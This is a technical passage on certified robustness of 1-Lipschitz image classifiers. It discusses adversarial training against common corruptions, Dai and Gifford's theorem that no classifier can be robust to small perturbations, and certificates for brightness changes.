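A certificate gives only a lower limit on robustness, so a 1-Lipschitz network might withstand lighting changes, rotation and noise far better than its certified radius suggests. Running one on corrupted and rotated pictures would test this. Hu and colleagues report no such test, and the tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes none for any 1-Lipschitz network. The closest evidence is in *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity* (2018), which reports that a Lipschitz-based training method made small ResNets more robust to perturbed pictures, but those networks had no certificates.

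Adversarial training may protect a network against changes larger than those used in training. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against worst-case changes of ℓ2 size 0.1 reached 83.4% accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training. Most of the corruptions were more than ten times as large as the training changes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same kind of training raised accuracy on corrupted pictures only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

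LipNeXt also has low accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 scored 69.8% under the brightness changes of ImageNet-C, which is higher than LipNeXt's best score on clean images. Under Gaussian noise the ResNet-50 scored 44.9%, so LipNeXt would score higher there if the noise took fewer than 12 points off its best clean score.

### A limit that applies to every classifier

Better training will probably lengthen the certified radii, but there may be a limit to how long they can get. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit on robustness for every possible classifier, including a human one. They consider all pictures of n by n pixels with h colour channels and b bits per value. A class is the set of all pictures given the same label, and they call it interesting if it is non-empty and contains at most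 half of all possible pictures. At most one class can be larger than that.

For any c > 0, less than a share 2e^(−c²/2) of an interesting class can withstand every change of ℓ2 size

c + 2n√h / 2^b.

For an ordinary ImageNet picture, n = 224, h = 3 and b = 8, so the second term is 3.03. Setting the share to 1% gives c = 3.26, for a total of about 6.3. A change no larger than 6.3 can therefore alter the label of more than 99% of the pictures in every interesting class. Brightening a picture by about four grey levels is a change of about that size. A companion result, which uses the number of changed values instead of distance, shows that altering about 634 of the 150,528 values is enough for the same 99%.

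The proof relies on the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a set lies close to its edge. If many pictures were deep inside a class, those pictures and all their neighbours would form a set larger than the class itself.

The theorem covers all possible pictures, nearly all of which look like random static, and a classifier can be extremely fragile on those but very robust on many photographs. One of Dai and Gifford's examples is a classifier that averages all the pixel values and gives one label if the average is below 0.5 and another if it is not. In random static the average is almost always within a fraction of a grey level of 0.5, so a tiny brightening can change the label. But a photograph with an average of 0.3 would have to move a distance of 78 to reach the boundary.

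### Could an ℓ2 certificate cover a change of lighting?

Dai and Gifford's theorem does not rule out such a network. It sets no limit on the radius for photographs, which are a vanishingly small share of all possible images. Even for static, it does not exclude a radius of 1.52, which would cover a change of one grey level in every pixel.

The stronger objection is that a ball large enough to include visible brightening also includes pictures in which a blank square hides, say, a distant bird, and the classifier would still have to answer "bird". Dai and Gifford similarly point out that people can recognise a parachute from a few thin lines drawn over a picture. A classifier that ignored every small change would therefore miss things that people see.

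A 1-Lipschitz network can handle uniform brightening by first subtracting each colour channel's mean from the picture. This subtraction has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the network keeps its certificate. Its scores then stay the same however much the picture is brightened, as long as no pixel reaches the clipping limits, and the certified radius remains available for other changes. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some small change alters the label and doesn't require that change to be brightening. The method doesn't extend to contrast, because dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small changes to nearly uniform pictures without limit.

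Certificates for a transformation parameter avoid the same difficulty for more kinds of lighting change. The smoothing methods described earlier certified about 70% of ImageNet pictures for brightness shifts of up to 0.4. Such a shift can move a picture a distance of up to 155, whereas LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1.
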